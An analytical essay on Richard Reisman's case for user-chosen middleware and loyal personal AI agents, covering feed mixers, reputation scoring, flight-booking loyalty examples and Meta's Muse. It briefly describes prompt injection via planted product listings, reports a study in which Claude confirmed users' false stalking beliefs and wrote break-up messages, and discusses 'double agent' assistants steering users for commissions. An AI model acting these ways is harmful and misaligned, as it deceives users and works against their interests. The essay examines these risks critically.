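# Richard Reisman on Personal AI Agents and Loyalty to the User

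## From social media filters to personal AI agents

Richard Reisman is an American inventor and technology-policy writer. He argues that the software between a person and an online service should work for that person, who should be able to choose it. He first made this argument about social media feeds. Since 2024 he has extended it to personal AI agents, which make decisions and take actions for one individual. Most of what he says about agents builds on his argument about feeds.

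### Background

Reisman is a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank that works on technology policy. Before that he ran and advised businesses and developed online services. The foundation's profile, *Richard Reisman*, lists over 50 media-technology patents, licensed by more than 200 companies, and a book, *FairPay*, about new ways of charging for digital services. The patents are now in the public domain, according to a newer profile from the Knight First Amendment Institute, also titled *Richard Reisman*.

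Some of those patents ended up in court. In 2004 the British company BTG, which held a licence from Reisman's firm Teleshuttle, sued Microsoft and Apple over a patent on updating software through the web. A BTG subsidiary sued Microsoft separately over three more patents, targeting Windows features that included offline browsing, as Hicks reported in *Microsoft, Apple Sued over Software-Updating Tech* (2004). BTG's law firm, Finnegan, reports favorable settlements with Microsoft in *BTG International, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp*. The lawsuits all concerned ways of getting software and web pages onto a user's computer. They suggest that Reisman knows how such systems work, but they aren't much evidence either way about his policy ideas.

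Reisman recounts where those ideas came from in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, 'Who Does It Serve?'* (2025). He learned to program in a summer job at Bell Labs. Around 1970, he watched Douglas Engelbart repeat his 1968 demonstration of interactive computing. Engelbart wanted computers to augment human intelligence, an aim that Reisman contrasts with early notions of artificial intelligence. Around the same time, Reisman tried Ted Nelson's hyperlinks and studied Murray Turoff's system for group discussions by computer.

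The experience closest to his later proposals came around 1990, when he was working on news feeds for financial markets and saw that individual traders could select their own filters. Those traders already had roughly what he would later want for everybody. He writes that he took it for granted that new tools would be customizable for the people using them. (This is a recollection from 35 years later in an opinion piece, so it's better evidence of how he sees his work now than of what he thought in 1990.)

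### Platforms, middleware and delegation

A platform is a company-run service, such as Facebook or Amazon, that sets the terms on which its users see content and act. Middleware is independent software between the user and the platform that filters, ranks or manages things on the user's behalf. Many people already use a simple kind, such as an ad blocker they installed to remove advertisements from a news site's pages. Speakers at a Knight Institute event where Reisman appeared used the same example, as Tyler reported in *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control* (2026).

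Delegation means authorizing a person, service or program to make choices or take actions for you. You delegate in a small way when you install an ad blocker, or when you give a neighbor your keys and ask them to take in parcels. In the parcel example, you are the principal, the person someone acts for, and the neighbor is your agent.

The principal-agent problem is the risk that an agent serves its own interests, or a third party's, instead of the principal's. The standard example is selling a house. Waiting another month for an extra $10,000 matters a lot to the seller, but an estate agent on a 1.5% commission would earn only $150 more and may well recommend taking today's offer. The agent doesn't have to lie, and the seller will find it hard to tell bad advice from good.

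Reisman sees social media feeds in these terms, calling the algorithms that decide what reaches a person's attention "attention agents". Nobody can read everything, so users need the kind of ranking that a platform's algorithm does. But the platform earns its money from advertising, so it gains when people stay longer. The user is in the same position as the seller, but also never hired the agent and usually can't replace it.

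### The 2022 argument for delegation

Reisman set out his remedy most compactly in *Delegation, Or, The Twenty Nine Words That The Internet Forgot* (Reisman and Riley, 2022), written with Chris Riley, then a fellow at the R Street Institute, another US think tank. The paper starts from Section 230, the 1996 US law best known for shielding platforms from liability for what their users post. The law's opening statement of policy includes the goal of encouraging technologies that "maximize user control over what information is received by individuals". Reisman and Riley read this as Congress choosing individual control over central control, a choice they say lawmakers and platforms then neglected.

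That clause is a statement of aims, so it gives no user a right to demand anything from a platform. Congress was also worried about indecent material at the time, and the filters it had in mind were probably closer to parental controls than to a rival ranking of a Facebook feed, which didn't exist yet. But Zuckerman (2026), a public-policy scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, agrees with Reisman and Riley that this part of the law anticipated middleware that protects users' control.

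But people can't exercise this control by hand. Reisman and Riley point to privacy law, where regulators first relied on "notice and choice" (tell people what happens to their data and let them decide). Reisman and Riley judge that approach largely a failure, and they say the cookie banners Europe added later leave many users with annoyance and an illusion of choice. Platforms respond to calls for better controls by saying that few users are willing or able to specify what they want, and Reisman and Riley concede that the platforms have a point. Cookie banners are a somewhat unfair test, since the sites that design them often gain when visitors click "accept", but it's hard to believe that many people would tune a ranking algorithm themselves, even with a well-designed settings page.

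So people need an intermediary that they choose themselves. Reisman and Riley borrow the idea of the "infomediary", short for information intermediary, which John Hagel and Jeffrey Rayport described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1997. In the original commercial version, as the law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Infomediaries*, consumers tell the infomediary what they like. It lets marketers reach the right consumers without learning who they are, and it uses its members' combined demand to bargain for better deals. In Reisman and Riley's version, the infomediary also holds the user's data apart from the platform, applies the user's criteria to the feed, and seeks payment from platforms for the user's data and attention. Users can keep their choices as simple as they like, and the infomediary handles the details.

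Infomediaries never took off. Reisman and Riley say this is because none has gathered enough users to negotiate with the platforms. The problem looks circular, since an infomediary without bargaining power has little to offer the users who would give it that power. Goldman also observes that the model only works if consumers trust the infomediary completely. A user who delegates to a chosen intermediary therefore still has a principal-agent problem, but with a party they can dismiss. That is an improvement if good alternatives exist and the user can tell when to switch.

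The legal scholar Olivier Sylvain doubts that this is enough. Tyler reports that Sylvain argued at the Knight Institute event that platforms know far more than their users and exploit the gap, and that treating "the user as a solution" compounds the existing problem. Zuckerman, who favors middleware, called it partial and imperfect at the same event. Sylvain's objection seems strongest against the version in which each person configures their own feed, which Reisman also rejects. It is weaker against delegation to an expert service, though someone still has to choose the service.

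### Freedom of impression

Reisman calls what the user gains "freedom of impression." It is a person's freedom to decide what information reaches them, the counterpart to freedom of expression. The phrase goes back at least to his essay *The Internet Beyond Social Media Thought-Robber Barons* (2021), which *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) cites for it. He discusses the idea most fully in *From Freedom of Speech and Reach to Freedom of Expression and Impression* (2023).

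There he argues that people once had this freedom without needing a word for it. Someone in an eighteenth-century coffee house who disliked the conversation could leave and find another. Online, people depend on filters to select from the speech of billions, and whoever runs a filter decides what each listener hears.

Reisman then separates three points at which someone can intervene. A platform can block a post or ban its author before anyone sees the post, which he thinks should be a last resort. It can add friction that slows a post's spread. It can also select what goes into each person's feed, which is where freedom of impression applies. On this view, the legitimacy of a ranking decision depends on who authorized it. When a platform pushes a post down the feed, its author may feel silenced, sometimes with good reason, but the author has no complaint if a filter the listener chose does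 the same thing, because people have always been free not to listen.

This answers the speaker's complaint well and partly explains the idea's appeal to American policymakers. Reisman and Riley expected user control to raise fewer free-speech problems than rules about content. As Goodman (2026) recounts in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, direct regulation of feeds became even harder in 2024, when the Supreme Court strongly signaled in *Moody v. NetChoice* that the First Amendment protects platforms' own moderation choices.

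The argument is weaker on harm to other people. Someone might choose a filter that delivers only conspiracy theories, and this would also harm neighbors and fellow voters. Reisman replies that research has found social media's echo-chamber effect to be real but narrow, that control from above would be paternalistic, and that communities can steer people toward a wider mix of views. He gives the research only one sentence, which is too little to reassure a reader already worried about echo chambers.

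### The ACCESS Act

If platforms won't deal with intermediaries voluntarily, a law could make them. Reisman and Riley hope the ACCESS Act (Augmenting Compatibility and Competition by Enabling Service Switching), a US Senate bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, will do this. Two of its three main provisions would let users take their data elsewhere and make large platforms work with competing ones. The third, "delegatability", would let users authorize a third party to manage their content and settings directly, through an interface that the platform would have to provide. In the latest version, this requirement applies to communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly US users, and the third party must act in the user's best interests, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *As Big Tech Fights Antitrust Enforcement in the Courts, Warner, Colleagues Reintroduce*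 (2025).

Warner has introduced the bill in the Senate four times, and each time it stalled after being referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.2521 in Other Congresses* records this for the versions of October 2019 and May 2022, and its *S.2521* does so for the version of July 2023. BillTrack50 lists referral, on the day of introduction, as the last action on the May 2025 version. Goodman, writing in July 2026, confirms that Congress never adopted this proposal or any other regulation of digital platforms. The European Union did enact a similar law, the Digital Markets Act, which also binds the largest American platforms. Reisman cites its provisions for "third parties authorized by end users" as a parallel. Goodman adds that the act's interoperability rules have been difficult to enforce in cases involving Meta and Apple. It is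 still mostly a guess whether many people would delegate if they could.

### The 2024 middleware report

By then Reisman had largely dropped "infomediary" for "middleware" because other people in the debate were using it. He also tried "feedware", which didn't catch on. "Middleware" already had a meaning in software engineering. A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama gave it the newer meaning in 2020, when it proposed "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers".

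In April 2024, the Foundation for American Innovation and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held a symposium to work out what this would take in practice. Hogg and colleagues published the resulting report that December. Reisman is one of seven contributors, along with Fukuyama and the Stanford legal scholar Daphne Keller, so the report's positions aren't his alone. The contributors narrow the definition to open, third-party services that users select and can combine. Their examples include independent fact-checking of tweets, a choice of news feeds on Facebook, and a filter that reorders Amazon's search results to favor sustainable goods made domestically.

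The social network Bluesky already lets users build custom feeds and subscribe to other people's. On the largest platforms, though, middleware can do only what the owner permits, and Hogg and colleagues note that X, formerly Twitter, became less open after earlier steps toward openness. They also take the risks of middleware, including polarization, harassment and loss of privacy, more seriously than Reisman's essays tend to. They mention AI briefly, suggesting that much of the discussion may soon apply to agents acting on behalf of users.

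### From filtering to acting

Reisman had already drawn that connection in his notes for a June 2024 talk, *Middleware Agents for Distributed Control of Internet Services*, which put infomediaries, delegation and personal AI agents into one line of development. The simplest example is the web browser, which engineers have long called a "user agent" because it requests and displays pages for the person using it. For the most advanced agents, he used the slogan "Have your AI call my AI". By 2025 he was describing agents that would negotiate with companies' agents over who may use a person's data and on what terms.

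A feed filter chooses what a person sees. An AI agent can also buy things, negotiate, change account settings and write messages in that person's name. Goodman argues that recommendation algorithms let platforms control what people see, and that agents could let platforms control what people do. She also thinks an independent agent could help its user find better deals and get past manipulative website designs. The Office of Senator Mark Warner now says in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) that the ACCESS Act anticipated consumer agents. This claim has some support, since the 2025 version already covered a user's "online interactions" as well as their settings. In July 2026 Warner introduced a separate bill on agents, the AI AGENT Act, which went to the same committee.

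Mistakes do more harm when software acts for the user. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York". A biased filter might put the wrong hotels at the top of the list, but the traveler still sees the prices and decides. An agent picks a hotel and pays, and the traveler may learn from a card statement that it cost twice their usual budget. The agent might have misunderstood, or its maker might take a commission from the hotel, and the traveler can't easily tell which. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's new bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

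An agent also needs far more access than a filter does. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) mentions email, shopping accounts and credit cards in its summary of the bill. That access makes the agent worth attacking. Language models sometimes mistake text on a web page for their user's instructions, so a dishonest seller can plant instructions in a product listing, a trick known as prompt injection. A filter manipulated this way shows its user a bad listing, while an agent might make an unauthorized purchase or hand over personal information.

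Reisman's original justification also fits agents less well than filters. Freedom of impression works as an argument because listening is mostly the listener's own business, and the clause in Section 230 likewise concerns information that people receive. Buying and negotiating always involve someone else, who needs to know whether the agent speaks for its user and whether the user will stand by the deal. A right to refuse to listen doesn't by itself give anyone a right to send software into a shop to do business. The case against leaving the job to the platform still applies, however, and is probably stronger, because a platform whose agent holds the user's credit card has more to gain from disloyalty than one that only ranks posts.

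## Delegating attention and judgment

Reisman's most detailed account of what people should delegate to software is about feeds, where the software only has to sort items and people still judge what is worth reading. In *New Logics for Governing Human Discourse in the Online Era* (2024), a policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, he argues that an attention agent should collect and combine signs of what people thought of a post, rather than assess its quality itself. Explicit signs, such as an expert's rating, tend to be accurate but take effort to provide. Likes, shares and comments are cruder, but users produce them in huge numbers without being asked.

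Reisman gave two reasons for leaving the judgment with people. The practical reason was that the AI of the time made too many errors and missed the context of what people wrote. This reason is much weaker now, because a current model can probably distinguish a sound explanation of a vaccine from a bad one more reliably than a count of likes can. His other reason was that people should trust only humans to oversee decisions about which content is authentic. This doesn't depend on error rates, so his argument now rests mostly on it. In *Beyond the State of the Art in Social Media (and AI)* (2025), a post on his blog, he still wanted algorithms to distill human judgment, not replace it.

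### The feed mixer

Reisman's design has two layers. The lower layer consists of many separate services, each ranking posts by something specific, such as a subject, a mood or a set of values. The upper layer is a "feed mixer" that merges their rankings into a single feed, using weights that the user sets. He compares it to a sound engineer's mixing desk. Users could save presets for different moods, such as one for following the news and another for winding down. He suggests that the same approach could extend to advertising. Some people would pay to see no ads, while others would pay nothing and see more ads but still choose what kind.

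The numbers in this example don't come from Reisman. A user subscribes to three ranking services, run by a local newspaper, a doctors' association and a public library. Each service scores two items from 0 to 1.

| Service | Item A: road closure | Item B: vaccine explainer | Usual weight | Weight before a drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local newspaper | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Doctors' association | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
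| Public library | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The mixer multiplies each score by the service's weight and adds up the results. With the usual weights, item A gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.53. Item B gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.62, so the vaccine explainer comes first. Before a drive, the user turns the newspaper up to 0.8 and the other two down to 0.1 each. Item A now gets 0.75 and item B gets 0.49, so the order reverses, although every score is the same as before. (If the other two services split the remaining weight equally, the order flips once the newspaper's weight passes about 0.58.)

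The sliders can mislead because a service's influence depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its weight, and the user sees only the weight. Suppose the newspaper's software gives middling scores, 0.55 for the road closure and 0.45 for the explainer. With the newspaper's slider at 0.8, the road closure totals 0.47 and the explainer 0.53, so the explainer still ranks first. A good mixer would put all the scores on a common scale first, and whoever writes the mixer decides how. The user therefore has to trust the mixer's maker as well as the services it combines.

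Reisman wants ranking to replace most removal of posts. Deleting a post for one flaw removes it for everybody, including people who had good reason to read it, while a low ranking hides it only from users whose mix counts the flaw heavily. For the worst material, he proposes ranking so low that the post never appears in a feed, though users could still ask for it directly if it's legal. A weighted sum can't do this by itself, because a scam detector with a weight of 0.1, for example, can move an item's total by at most 0.1. The mixer would also need to give some services a veto.

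### Rating the raters

Scores based on a plain count of likes give a bot the same weight as a thoughtful reader. Reisman proposes to "rate the raters and weight the ratings". He takes the idea from PageRank, Google's original method for ordering search results, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that other important pages link to. In Reisman's version, a like counts for more if it comes from someone with a good reputation, which depends on how other reputable people have responded to them. Because each score depends on other scores, PageRank starts every page with the same score and recalculates repeatedly until the scores settle. In a made-up example, 40 likes from accounts with a reputation of 0.1 would add up to 4, while six likes from accounts with a reputation of 0.9 would add up to 5.4.

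Reisman dates his proposal to a 2004 patent application. He would keep separate reputations for different subjects and communities, since a cardiologist may know nothing about tax. People would need a lasting identity to build a reputation, but they could use an alias, and even a bot could earn one. He expects people to take care of their reputations because they can quickly lose a reputation that took a long time to build.

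People will also try to cheat, for example by having a hundred fake accounts praise each other's posts. Reisman calls this a cat-and-mouse game and points to the methods researchers developed when people began faking links to fool search engines. One of them, TrustRank, starts from known authorities and uses them to assess everyone else. That helps against fakes, but someone has to choose the authorities, and Reisman would leave that choice mostly to users, with some input from institutions. Cheating is probably harder to stop on social media than it was in search, because a like takes less effort to fake than a website.

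### Why individual choice is too little

The mixer and the reputation scores are part of a larger scheme that Reisman sets out in *Three Pillars of Human Discourse* (2024). The first pillar, individual agency, is a person's freedom and ability to choose what to hear, what to say and which groups to join. The second, social mediation, is the way people filter, reconsider and reword a message as they pass it on. The third, reputation, is shared knowledge about whom to trust. Reisman thinks most proposals for middleware are mistaken in dealing only with agency.

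His main reason is that people learn very little firsthand. Someone who hears a rumor at work usually hears a colleague's doubts along with it, and knows whether that colleague tends to be right. For centuries coffee houses, churches, unions, universities and newspapers helped people judge what they heard, and Reisman argues that platforms have pushed these institutions aside without replacing them. Giving everyone a choice of filters wouldn't bring them back. People choosing alone could easily choose badly or sort themselves into hostile camps.

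Reisman argues that the pillars make up for each other's weaknesses. Communities show people better options and add context to them, the freedom to leave stops a community from becoming overbearing, and reputation gives everybody a reason to listen to careful sources. This is plausible for a town or a profession, but less convincing for a group formed around a conspiracy theory. Its members would have joined freely, given the best reputations to the theory's most inventive promoters, and passed along their posts, so all three pillars would be in place. Reisman's safeguard is that people belong to many groups and can mix feeds from all of them. That's true of most people, but probably less true of those most at risk.

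In *How to Think About Making AI and Social Media Pro-Human* (November 2026), Reisman extends the argument to AI. He says it must be "pro-community" as well as "pro-individual", meaning that it should help people connect with each other. He sees AI and social media merging, because AI already shapes what people see in their feeds, is starting to take over some of the filtering, and learns from what people post. He worries about a "post-social" world in which people mostly talk to computers. Even an assistant that serves its user well in every conversation could leave that user with fewer reasons to talk to friends.

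This adds a requirement to the idea of an agent that works for one person, but it leaves open what the agent should do when the two aims conflict, for instance when a user wants help avoiding everyone they know.

### Democratic decisions

Reisman is stricter about delegating decisions that a group has to make together. He wrote in July 2025 that democratic decisions get their legitimacy from how people reach them. AI can help people deliberate, but it "cannot bestow legitimacy". Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bypass. Software could summarize and translate 4,000 public comments, point out where the opposing camps agree, and perhaps predict the vote to within a percentage point. On Reisman's view, the town would still have to hold the vote, because the residents wouldn't have made a decision until they voted.

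Two speakers he cites from a symposium at the Knight First Amendment Institute help explain the limit. Kevin Feng observed that AI is most useful to people who already have a concrete idea of what they want, whereas democracy has to find a way forward when there are no concrete answers. Spencer Overton thought AI might help bridge opposing views, but saw moral and practical reasons to preserve some disagreement.

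The limit fits a little awkwardly with the rest of Reisman's position. He holds that a feed's ranking is legitimate if the listener authorized whoever did the ranking. By the same reasoning, a resident who authorizes an agent to vote on the bypass has authorized the vote. He could reply that deliberation changes people's minds, and that an agent working from last month's preferences leaves no room for this. That seems right, but the same objection would also apply to a feed preset left unchanged for a year. He also wants personal agents to negotiate with companies' agents, and it isn't clear where negotiation, which people may delegate, becomes deliberation, which they may not.

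### Effort and isolation

Reisman has long conceded that few people will tune a feed by hand, so he proposes relying on familiar brands. Most people know roughly what they'll get from CNN or Fox News without studying their editorial policies. In a January 2025 blog post, he imagines *The New York Times* running ranking services that draw on the reactions of its editors, its subscribers or both. A user could choose to follow only the readers. Local papers, libraries, sports clubs and churches could offer similar services. The user would pick a few names they recognize, and saved presets would handle most of the remaining choices. He also points to the iPhone, which had about a dozen apps in 2007. Apple opened its App Store a year later with about 500 apps from outside developers, and users saw little of the complicated systems behind them.

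This makes choosing much easier, but many people would probably keep their app's default mix, and whoever set it would then have much of the power that platforms have now. Brands are also only a rough guide. Readers trust the *Times* for its reporting, which is weak evidence that it can rank strangers' posts well, and the newspaper would gain from putting its own articles near the top.

The other worry is echo chambers. Reisman relies on social mediation to widen what people see, and he also proposes optional "bridging" services that look for posts likely to appeal across a divide. He suggests that splitting one global network into many communities would slow the spread of harmful posts, much as the dividers in an ice-cube tray keep water from sloshing. He acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how filter bubbles work or how much harm they do.

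The ice-cube tray is a good argument about contagion, but it doesn't help with isolation, because the dividers are what worry people. Bridging services address isolation directly, but only for people who want them, and someone who has come to despise the other side is unlikely to sign up. Exposure can also backfire, as the brief's own references show. A 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarized. Reisman's reply works best for people who are curious but badly served by their current feed, and there may be many of them.

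### Whether users notice

Reisman's reliance on choice also assumes that people can tell when a service is bad for them. *Agency, Vocation, and AI*, an essay from the Christian organization Octet Collaborative, cites a finding that the chatbot conversations that disempower users most also get higher approval. The essay infers that, in the short term, people like giving up their agency.

The finding comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't match those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. In the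 severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that government agencies were stalking them, called their partners toxic, or wrote break-up messages for them to send word for word.

The researchers started with 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12–19, 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly generous test on a four-level scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Anthropic's summary gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (under 1%).

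The approval result comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for beliefs, value judgments and actions alike. Some transcripts suggested that the harm had actually happened. Among these, approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own, but still above average when they had come to believe something false.

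So Octet Collaborative's version is too strong. In most of these conversations, Sharma and colleagues measured only a risk of harm, and approval dropped in some of the cases where harm showed. That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found those cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will rate it lower. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Users may have liked being agreed with rather than the loss of agency itself.

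Sharma and colleagues don't count all delegation as a loss. In their view, someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars hasn't lost anything that matters to their values. By that standard, it's fine to let software sort a feed as long as the result reflects what the user cares about. This view is closer to Reisman's than that of the essay's author, who holds that agency "cannot be exercised by delegation". That position would rule out most of what Reisman proposes.

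The study still poses a problem for a view that relies on user choice. Competition between attention agents only works if people leave the bad ones, and the users who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings. Reputation scores have a similar problem if they draw on approval in the moment, because a service that flatters its users will score higher. Sharma and colleagues recommend training AI on longer-term outcomes, and asking people again a month later would help with messages they regret sending. But it would help much less with false beliefs, since people who hold them don't know that anything is wrong.

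Platforms have the same reason to chase approval, so none of this favors leaving the choice to them. If anything, it supports Reisman's claim that individual choice is not enough. Someone who has come to believe in a plot against them won't switch services. A sister or a doctor might talk them out of the belief, but only if she or he knows what messages the person has been getting from the software. In Reisman's design, users also choose which communities influence their feeds, so a user can exclude everyone who would object.

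## What it means for an agent to be loyal

Reisman tests any AI system by asking whom it serves. He and Richard Whitt of the GLIA Foundation, which promotes trustworthy online intermediaries, centered their 2024 essay *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* on this question. Reisman made the case again on his own in July 2025.

### The case for loyal agents

The essay begins with Reisman and Whitt's claim that AI will increasingly shape what people know about the world and how they act on it, and will also act for them. For example, when someone asks an agent to book a flight, the agent tells them which flights exist and then buys one. This was mostly a forecast in 2024, but companies now sell agents that do it.

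The next premise is that an agent built by a platform has divided interests. Reisman argues that nudging large platforms to align their AI with users and society won't be enough to avoid "crippling principal-agent problems". *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), by other researchers, makes a similar case. It predicts that the first successful agents will belong to platforms and increase platforms' existing power, for example through closer surveillance and a cut of each transaction. It proposes instead an "agent advocate" with no competing obligations, which could run on the user's own hardware. These arguments about incentives give a reason to suspect a platform's agent, but they don't show that any particular agent has cheated its user.

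Reisman and Whitt also argue that no developer can align a single system with everyone, because people want different things. As stated, this seems to me the weakest step in their argument, since one company can run one model that books aisle seats for some customers and window seats for others. Differences between users matter more when their interests conflict, because an agent that negotiates rent for both a tenant and their landlord can't be fully loyal to either.

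They conclude that each agent should faithfully serve its own user, and that broader alignment should come from agents negotiating with each other on behalf of communities as well as individuals. This resembles a court case, where each side has a loyal lawyer and a fair result should come from their contest. But courts also have judges and rules of evidence, and people still lose because they couldn't afford a good lawyer.

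### Agenticity and agentiality

The essay's vocabulary comes from Whitt, who had already distinguished two dimensions of AI agency in a February 2024 talk, *Promoting Two Dimensions of AI Agency*. Whitt (2025) gives the fullest account in *Rise of the Knowmebots*.

Agenticity is how well a system can pursue goals with little supervision. Whitt takes the idea from a 2023 OpenAI white paper, which breaks it down into the complexity of the goal and the environment, the ability to adapt, and independence from human help. An agent that notices a canceled flight and rebooks it overnight has high agenticity.

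Agentiality, Whitt's term, is the degree to which a system is authorized to represent its user and actually does so. An ad blocker has very little agenticity but can have a lot of agentiality. A LessWrong post, *the word agent is ambiguous*, draws nearly the same distinction with two questions about any agent, "who do they work for?" and "are they agentic?"

Whitt wants an agent's capability and its relationship with its user to grow together. The more an agent can do, the more it needs a sound relationship with its user, and a deeper relationship justifies a wider range of actions. If capability grows faster than the relationship, the agent may become a "double agent", which claims to represent its user while covertly working for someone else. Whitt credits the security expert Bruce Schneier with applying the phrase to AI assistants. A more capable double agent is more dangerous because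 people give a useful assistant more access and check its work less.

Whitt's definition combines authorization with faithful representation, but an agent can have the first without the second. A traveler who taps "I agree" has authorized the agent, even if it then chooses flights based on commission. Anyone can check whether the traveler tapped the button, but it's much harder to check whether the agent represents them faithfully.

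### A $300 flight and a $340 flight

Suppose a traveler asks an agent for the best-value flight to Chicago on Friday. Two flights have the same times and baggage rules, but one costs $300, while the other costs $340 and pays the agent's maker a $30 commission.

A loyal agent books the $300 flight. Booking the $340 flight costs the traveler an extra $40 and earns the agent's maker a $30 commission, so together they are $10 worse off. If the traveler instead paid the maker $35 to ignore commissions, each would be $5 better off than with the $340 flight. This is a decent argument for paying for an agent directly, but the traveler first has to know about the extra $40, which the receipt for the $340 flight doesn't show.

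One odd booking is weak evidence of disloyalty, because the agent might have preferred the $340 flight for its shorter layover. To test whether the commission changed the choice, an auditor could repeat the request many times, switching the commission from one airline to the other, and see whether the bookings switch too.

**The agent discloses the commission.** If it shows both flights, mentions the $30 and lets the traveler choose, the traveler can protect their own interests. A sentence in the terms of service protects them much less, especially when the agent pays without asking. Disclosure reveals the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, so the agent may still be recommending the worse flight.

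If the traveler asked for the more expensive airline, the loyal choice is the $340 flight, even though the agent's maker collects a $30 commission on it. The traveler may want that airline's points, or may have had a bad experience with the other one. The agent should mention the $40 difference if the traveler might not know about it, even though the commission gives the maker a reason to want it left out.

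A user with a gambling problem might tell an agent not to let them travel to Las Vegas, then a month later tell it to spend the rent money on a nonrefundable ticket there. Booking the ticket would follow the user's latest instruction but probably harm their interests. Whitt quotes two definitions of alignment with a user that give different answers here. Under OpenAI's definition, an aligned system follows the user's goals, which favors booking the ticket. Under Google DeepMind's, an aligned assistant benefits the user, when asked and in the ways the user expects, and this ticket would be hard to call a benefit.

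Reisman says personal AI tools must be loyal "in the ways that those human users decide best fit them". This standard settles the case of the more expensive airline, and it rules out a company substituting its own idea of a good life for the user's. It doesn't settle the Las Vegas case, because the user made two conflicting decisions. In *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, Schrage (2026) argues that classical principal-agent theory wrongly assumes the principal is a single self. The main difficulty, according to Schrage, is working out which self a faithful agent should serve.

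One solution is for users to say in advance which instruction takes priority, for instance by having the agent wait until morning before any large purchase. This fits Reisman's wording but covers only harms the user foresaw. For most other harms, I think the agent should warn the user and then obey, as a good human travel agent would.

A user may ask a loyal agent to do something that would harm someone else, such as cancel an ex-partner's flight using a password the user still remembers. Loyalty doesn't excuse this, and Reisman also wants agents to be "responsible", which presumably rules it out. A lawful request can be harder to judge, such as reserving the two refundable seats beside the user's and cancelling them an hour before departure. One person doing this is a nuisance, but if millions of agents did it, airlines could stop offering refundable fares. Reisman wants regulation to make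 AIs serve their users "first and foremost", even against "corporate or other interests", which, read literally, include the interests of passengers who wanted those seats. He would probably leave those interests to communities and to negotiation between agents, but a stranger on the standby list may have no one to represent them.

### Muse

Meta's Muse is a personal agent owned by a platform. Meta launched it in the United States on September 8, 2026, for people 18 and over. Ortutay reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that it can book travel, fill out forms and negotiate. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) compares it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a user's email, calendar or health information. A month before the launch, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had promised everyone an agent that would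 "work 24/7 on your behalf".

Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Muse has a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Meta says that Muse has no advertising and that conversations stay out of its advertising systems. Meta does train its AI on the conversations unless users opt out. It also plans a confidential version whose contents it can't observe, but Constantin points out that until then the advertising promise is "a policy rather than a property of the system".

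The technology writer John Battelle (2026) doesn't expect the policy to last. In *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, he argues that advertising is the foundation of Meta's profits and drives its product decisions, and he cites WhatsApp as a reason to doubt that Muse will stay free of ads. Agents also threaten the existing business, because software ignores ads designed for people. Commissions on purchases would be an obvious replacement. That's a guess about the future, and none of it is evidence that Muse steers anyone toward more expensive flights today.

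Muse's safeguards mostly deal with risks other than disloyalty. Constantin describes a separate virtual machine for each user, a record of every action, and a system called Sentinel that stops Muse to ask the user before any consequential action. These should help against theft and mistakes. But a traveler who sees "Book this flight for $340?" will probably say yes if the $300 flight never appeared on the screen. Even the confidential version could favor partner airlines if Meta had built in that preference. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* that each person "stays in control of their Muse", and this may well be true of permissions, but users have much less control over how Muse ranks their options and can't easily inspect the ranking.

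### Companies as fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone legally bound to act with care and loyalty for another, as a lawyer is for a client. Reisman wants agents that represent people "loyally, even as fiduciaries", and Whitt proposes such duties as the main protection against double agents. In *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy agents. Nobody could enforce a duty against the agent itself, because software isn't a legal person and has no assets.

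The companies would have at least four obligations. In the flight example, they'd have to disclose the $30. Even after disclosing it, they couldn't steer the traveler to the more expensive flight if that materially undermined the traveler's interests. They could use the traveler's data only to carry out the request, unless the traveler gave informed consent to another use, such as training a model. Muse's opt-out for training seems to fall short of informed consent. Finally, the companies would need the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, though not before every step.

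Genasci Smith and colleagues want disclosure but don't think it is enough on its own. It helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to, and an agent's user may never see the options the agent rejected.

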